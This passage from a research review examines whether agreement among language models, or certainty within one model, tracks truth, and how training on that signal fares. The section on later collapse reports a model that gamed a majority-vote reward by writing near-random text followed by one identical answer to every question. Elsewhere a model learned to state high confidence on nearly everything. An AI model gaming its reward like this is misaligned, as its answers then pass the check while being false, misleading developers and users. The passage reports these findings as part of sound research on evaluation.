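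Using models from different companies made little difference. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The larger panel was still less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, which reached 93.3%.

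These judges had only two options, so any two that were wrong necessarily made the same choice. Models may share fewer errors when a question has many possible wrong answers. For instance, Tan and colleagues found that one model repeated only 9.6% of another's stable errors.

### Does consensus between models track truth?

Polling several models works well for some tasks. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B answer each problem 12 times, then compared two ways of choosing among the answers. One took Qwen's most frequent answer. The other took the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies, each of which solved the problem once. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen's most frequent answer was right 11 times and the panel's choice was right 17 times. Seventeen was the maximum possible, because all 12 of Qwen's answers to each of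 the other 13 problems were wrong.

The panel helped less on GPQA's science questions, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu attributes the contrast to how often all four models give the same wrong answer. They never did so on the 2024 or 2025 AIME problems, but they did on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, most of which have ten options.

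Suppose all four models are wrong on the same 20% of questions, and on each of these, every model has an independent 80% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. All four will then give that answer on about 8% of all questions (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Adding models would lower this figure, unless the added models always gave that answer too.

Some of the apparent shared errors on GPQA could come from how Liu collected or marked the answers. The panel as a whole got only 37% of the questions right, while Ding measured 63% for one member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a subset of them.

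Consensus can also help rank models when nobody has an answer key. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, in two modes each, on reading the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, how often a model agreed with the majority had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy. This worked because the most common reading was usually correct. On one chart, where every symbol pointed right, the models shared a bias towards answering "right", so they could agree on the correct answer without reading the symbols.

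*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

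Comparing models' answers cannot expose an error when every model gives the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer.

Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still matched more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Agreement on a multiple-choice question may therefore partly reflect shared tendencies in choosing between options.

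*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) suggests using agreement between models as a signal that a question needs further checking with evidence, tools or a person. Disagreement is an especially clear reason to check, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. But a developer who checks only disputed answers will miss every error the models share.

### Looking up the answer

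A document can provide information that no model learned. Fan and colleagues used one to decide which claims in their experiment were true:

1. Fetch the Wikipedia article on the subject and divide it into passages.
2. Convert each passage and each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Select the passages whose lists are most similar to the claim's.
4. Ask GPT-4o whether those passages show the claim to be correct or incorrect, or don't give enough information.

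This comparison marked all 11 claims in the invented architect's biography as false, including one about an architecture award. Separate questioning had barely contradicted that claim. When asked to name an award Byrne had won, the model named other architecture awards, but someone can win more than one.

Looking up the claims also used fewer tokens than questioning the model about them. For a typical topic, the comparison with Wikipedia used about 100,000 tokens, while the extra questions, answers and contradiction checks used about 114,000. The experiment favoured lookup because it included only subjects that have a Wikipedia article. It also used the article as the standard of truth, so it can't show how often the lookup was wrong. Other automatic checkers make many mistakes. One cited by Wang, Wang and colleagues, which used GPT-4 and Google search, had an F1 score of only 0.63 at identifying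 false claims.

A lookup can miss a stable error when the source contains the same error. Suppose the town's website still lists Ana Ruiz as mayor months after she lost the election. The model may have learned her name from that page, in which case neither the page nor ten sites that copied it would provide independent evidence. The official election result would expose the error because it records the election directly and has a later date.

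Comparing a claim with a source can also fail when the source is correct. The search may select a passage about a different Ana Ruiz, or the model that reads the passage may misunderstand it. Many claims have no suitable source, and a result of "not enough information" doesn't tell the user whether the claim is true.

Many systems give a model documents before it answers instead of using them to check the answer afterwards. This can correct an outdated answer, but it can also create a new stable error, as the misleading passages in the experiment by Zhou, Medina and Chawla often did. If several models are given the same false page, they may all repeat its error.

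### Running a calculation

A calculation checks an answer against rules that don't depend on the model. Dividing 3691 by 7, 13 and 19 leaves remainders of 2, 12 and 5, so every divisor that gpt-3.5-turbo gave is wrong. A computer can almost instantly do all 17 divisions needed to show that 3691 is prime, and the result is the same however many times the model outputs "no".

A calculation can be carried out correctly and still give a false answer if it is set up wrongly. If the model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false law of gravity wrote a program using that law to find the force between two planets, the computer would do the arithmetic correctly but produce the wrong force. Rerunning the program or printing more decimal places would not expose the error. Someone would have to check the formula against a physics textbook or a measurement.

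A calculation may also show that an answer is wrong without providing the right one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems. On those problems, a single answer made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong samples. A checker can reject that answer every time it appears, but if the model never produces the right one, the user still has to solve the problem another way.

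### Learning from labelled falsehoods

People can also supply false statements, labelled as such. Karbasi and colleagues study what this adds in theory. Their detector, described earlier, has a list of possible worlds and must eventually settle on whether a model hallucinates, meaning that the model produces at least one statement that is false in the actual world. It can check whether the model produces a given statement and whether that statement is true in a given world on the list.

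True statements alone may not be enough to expose an error. In a simple example, the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In World 50, only the first 50 are true, and there is a similar world for every other number. There is also a world where every statement is true. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except that one.

Suppose the detector has seen statements 1 to 50, each of which it knows to be true. These examples fit World 50, where the model hallucinates, but they also fit the world in which everything is true. The examples can keep it from ever settling:

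1. New true statements keep arriving. If they never stop, everything is true, so the detector must eventually conclude that the model doesn't hallucinate.
2. Once it does, the examples start repeating the statements it has already seen. If they go on repeating forever, the later statements are false, so the detector must eventually change its verdict.
3. Once it changes, the next new statement arrives, and the process begins again.

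Every statement eventually appears as an example, so every statement is true in this world, but the detector keeps changing its answer forever. A true example can rule out a world with too few true statements, because the example is missing from that world, but it can never rule out a world with too many.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations from true examples is exactly as hard as working out which world on a list of possible worlds is the actual one. With such a detector, we could test each world by treating all of its statements as a model's output. The detector would eventually flag any world that contained a false statement, and the true examples would rule out any that lacked a true one. The first world left on the list would be the actual one. Dana Angluin had already shown that the actual world can be identified this way only for a restricted class of lists.

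The paper's example of an impossible case contains a mistake. Each world in the example consists of the multiples of one number, and a detector can work for this list of worlds, although the researchers state that none does. The detector can compute the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which eventually equals the number that defines the world, and then check the model's statements against that world. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

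Labelled falsehoods remove the difficulty. In World 50, statement 51 eventually appears with the label "false". The detector only has to look for a statement labelled false that the model produces. If it finds one, the model hallucinates, and no later example can change that. Until then, it classifies the model as not hallucinating.

The detector doesn't use the model's certainty, so it catches a consistently repeated error as easily as one that varies between answers. But it needs someone to label the error first, so it passes "the mayor is Ana Ruiz" until a person marks the statement as false. Karbasi and colleagues give no limit on how many labels this takes, and they leave open whether the method would work if some labels were wrong, for instance because the labellers believed a myth. The theory also assumes that the truth stays fixed.

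Nobody can label every falsehood, so a detector has to generalise from labelled examples. The probes that Cho and colleagues trained needed only a few hundred labelled answers to do well on popular misconceptions, but they did much worse on subjects missing from their training data. Labels can also be used to set a cut-off for a certainty score. Mohri and Hashimoto's method does this to limit the average error rate, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining claims are false. For both uses, the labelled answers need to include confident errors. Checking only uncertain answers would save expert time but miss the stable errors that the detector most needs to learn.

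## What happens when certainty stands in for truth in training?

Having experts check model output for accuracy is slow and expensive. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one model-written biography. At that rate, checking the 2,880 biographies used for training would take 432 hours. Measuring a model's certainty by sampling it repeatedly takes only computing time, so developers have tried training models on their own certainty instead.

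### Training a model to say what it is sure of

Tian and colleagues trained small Llama models in five steps:

1. Have the model write ten short biographies of the same person.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each biography into claims and turn each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?"
3. Sample 20 answers to each question and group those that mean the same.
4. Score each question by the share of samples that give the most common answer, and average these scores over the biography.
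5. Compare the biographies in pairs, and train the model to make the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

A second version of step 4 adds up the squares of the shares. If 70% of the samples give 1955 and 30% give 1953, the score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Both versions score the question, so a biography that gives 1953 gets as much credit as one that gives 1955. The training therefore steers the model towards subjects it is certain about, without favouring either date. A question that always gets the same false answer has the highest possible score, 1.

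For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to prefer biographies whose claims Wikipedia supported, according to an automatic checker. They also tested both methods on medical questions. These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, using the first version of step 4:

| Training | Biographies: right, wrong | Share right | Medical: right, wrong | Share right |
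|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.5, 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7, 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Preferring certainty | 11.7, 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9, 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Preferring support from Wikipedia | 19.3, 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3, 3.0 | 80.9% |

Training a model to prefer certainty removed 46% of the wrong claims from its biographies without using any reference text, but it also removed some correct ones. On medical questions it removed only 15% of the wrong claims, while training on examples chosen by checking claims against Wikipedia removed 52%. The comparison somewhat favours the Wikipedia version, because the researchers used the same kind of check to choose its training examples and to score the results. With Llama 2 Chat, which had already been trained as a chatbot, preferring certainty raised accuracy by only two points on biographies and one on medicine.

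### Filtering training text by a model's beliefs

The strongest case for training on a model's own judgement comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). The study trained three models with about 7 billion parameters on either Wikipedia text or text that the model itself had written. It also varied how the researchers removed doubtful claims from that text. One filter kept claims that a Wikipedia article supported. Another used a probe to keep claims that the model appeared to believe. The researchers kept the number of claims equal across these conditions. For biographies by Mistral 7B, the results were:

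| Training text | Filter | Claims that were right | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random removal | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Wikipedia check | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

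Using the model's own text with the probe gave the highest accuracy for all three models on biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. It beat the Wikipedia check by an average of 4.8 points, though by only 0.1 in the closest case. This is surprising because the text that passed the Wikipedia check contained fewer false claims. The study's explanation is that training a model on true but unfamiliar facts encourages it to make claims about things it doesn't know. The probe's benefit was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in web text, which fits this explanation.

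Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Removing claims at random raised Mistral's accuracy from 29.6% to 53.4%, since shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors. Before training, a typical biography had roughly 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones. With the probe, it had about 8 correct and 2 or 3 wrong, and the model refused nearly a third of requests.

The probe also depended on outside labels. It learned from claims about 250 other people, which an automatic checker had compared with Wikipedia. The result therefore shows that a model's activations can help extend a small set of labels to new claims, but not that agreement between samples would work as well.

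### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can use agreement more directly. In this kind of training, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program usually scores each answer by comparing it with a known solution. With a majority-vote reward, it instead samples many answers to a question, gives a score of 1 to every sample that matches the most common answer, and gives 0 to the rest.

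Suppose a model gives one false answer 45% of the time, the true answer 35% of the time, and various other answers 20% of the time. The false answer wins the vote. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training adds 1 to the winner's logit. This multiplies the winner's probability by e, about 2.718, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. After one round, the false answer has a probability of 0.45e / (0.45e + 0.55), or about 69%.

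| Rounds of training | False answer | True answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |

If the true answer had started at 45% and the false one at 35%, the true answer would have reached 86% instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on a majority reward drives the most probable answer towards 100%, whether or not it is true.

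The training also makes the error harder to detect. At the start, five samples would all give the false answer only 2% of the time, so a check for agreement would usually reveal a problem. After two rounds, the false answer is close to a stable error, and all five samples would give it 47% of the time.

With only a few samples per vote, the true answer can sometimes win by luck and take the lead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up ends up winning. In the simple case where each answer has its own logit and the training steps are small, the probability is approximately

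P(runner-up wins) = 1 − Φ(g / (σ√η))

Here g is the initial gap between the two leading logits, η is the size of each training step, σ measures the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap in the worked example is ln(0.45/0.35), or 0.25. The outcome depends more on chance when the gap is smaller or the steps are larger. In one simulation with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

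Hwang and colleagues also trained real models on 500 multiple-choice questions each. For the smallest Qwen model, 113 of the questions began with a wrong answer ranked first and the right one second. This isn't a natural rate, because the researchers chose a mix of questions where the leading answers were close and questions where they were far apart. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. In the groups of questions they kept training on, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed answer.

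### Early gains and later collapse

Majority rewards can still produce large improvements. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME maths competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA's science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although the other five models in the main experiment gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points. On several tests, single answers from the trained model were more accurate than majority votes from the original, so the training did more than teach the model to reproduce its earlier majority answers.

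Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong majority answer. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers got the correct reward even when the majority answer was wrong. In the worked example, only the "other" answers would get the correct reward, so just 20% of the rewards would be right. A lucky hit also doesn't help the true answer overtake a more common false answer to the same question, because the true answer gets 0 as well.

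Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward on larger sets of problems. On two of them, the model matched the peak accuracy of a copy trained on the real answers. On a third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the agreement reward suddenly increased. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

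Rewards based on other measures of certainty produced similar results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded models for concentrating their token probabilities. Most of the untuned models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting accuracy. They improved at first mainly because they followed instructions better, not because they reasoned better. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that performance rose and then fell with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own certainty or the agreement among its answers. How soon a model collapsed depended mainly on how well its initial confidence matched correctness. Models trained on small sets of questions did not collapse, even when all their initial majority answers were wrong.

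Even when training avoids collapse, performance on some questions can get worse. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual maths problems through majority-vote training. In their study, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% got worse. Most of the overall gain came from problems that the models could already solve sometimes. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse even though average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems this model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

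The damage was much smaller in a stronger model, Qwen3-4B. It got worse on only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems, because the right answer was already its most common answer on most of them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar mix of gains and losses across problems in a small Qwen model, and attributes the losses to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

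### Rewarding confidence that matches the facts

Training can also use certainty without treating it as truth. Suppose a model attaches a confidence p to a claim, and an outside check gives the claim a grade z, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score penalises the model by (z − p)². A false claim stated with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and the same claim stated with 10% confidence costs 0.01. If claims of a certain type are right with probability q, the average penalty is

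q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The model's average penalty is smallest when the confidence it reports matches how often such claims are right. Repeating a false claim more consistently doesn't reduce the penalty.

In practice, a model can learn the shortcut of being confident about nearly everything if the same reward also encourages correct claims. Liu and Wang (2026) tested this combined reward on Llama 3.1 8B in *Think Through Uncertainty*. The model learned this shortcut as its claims became more accurate, and about 95% of its confidence scores exceeded 0.9.

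Their method, CURE, therefore trains confidence and accuracy separately. The model first writes a list of claims with a confidence score for each, and an automatic checker grades the claims against evidence from web searches. Another model then rewrites the scores to match the grades, leaving the claims unchanged, and training teaches the original model to prefer the rewritten version. A later stage rewards accuracy. Each right claim gains 0.4 and each wrong one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. This stage doesn't apply the reward to the tokens that express confidence.

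| Test | Accuracy, original → CURE | AUROC of confidence, original → CURE |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 74.5% → 90.2% | 0.591 → 0.669 |
| Biography | 45.7% → 65.9% | 0.691 → 0.676 |

CURE made the answers much more accurate, but its confidence scores still separated right claims from wrong ones only moderately well. On biographies, they did this slightly less well than before, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.124 to 0.189. Like a probe, the model also has to generalise from graded claims to stable errors that nobody graded.

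### When certainty is a tolerable training signal

Rewarding the majority answer is reasonable when the true answer is already the model's most common one on most of the training questions. Under the simple rule in the worked example, accuracy eventually reaches the share of questions on which the true answer is the most common at the start, much as in Condorcet's calculation for a large jury. A developer can estimate this share by labelling a random sample of questions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports large gains from majority rewards only where a model was already well suited to the task. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 40.8 to 62.1 on one task but only from 1.5 to 1.8 on another.

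Hard questions are riskier, but they are also the ones whose labels are hardest to get. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of false majorities rises sharply with difficulty. Lucky hits may also become rarer as models reason more, because turning reasoning on makes the remaining wrong answers more alike.

Developers also need some labelled questions to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, and stopping when accuracy on those problems peaked kept accuracy on other tests close to its best. Agreement among the model's samples can't be used instead, because it rose while accuracy collapsed. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when the researchers chose them by how strongly the original model's samples agreed.

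It also helps if the reward doesn't come entirely from the model in training. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so the model couldn't earn rewards by giving one answer to everything. But fixed labels preserve the original model's false majorities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) stabilises training with a second view of the data or a reward separated from the current model, though neither necessarily corrects a false belief that survives rewording. Outside information can correct such beliefs. The tool-verification method checks answers with an external tool before the vote, and *TRUER* (2026) trains a correction model on separate labelled questions, with emphasis on cases where the majority answer is wrong and a minority answer is right.

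Using a model's certainty to leave out doubtful claims is safer than using it to choose which answer to reinforce. A false claim that the model repeats consistently may still get through, but the main drawback is lost detail.

Any of this training can make a model's false answers more consistent, so an agreement cut-off chosen before training may let them through. Developers therefore need fresh labels before they use agreement to check the trained model's answers.
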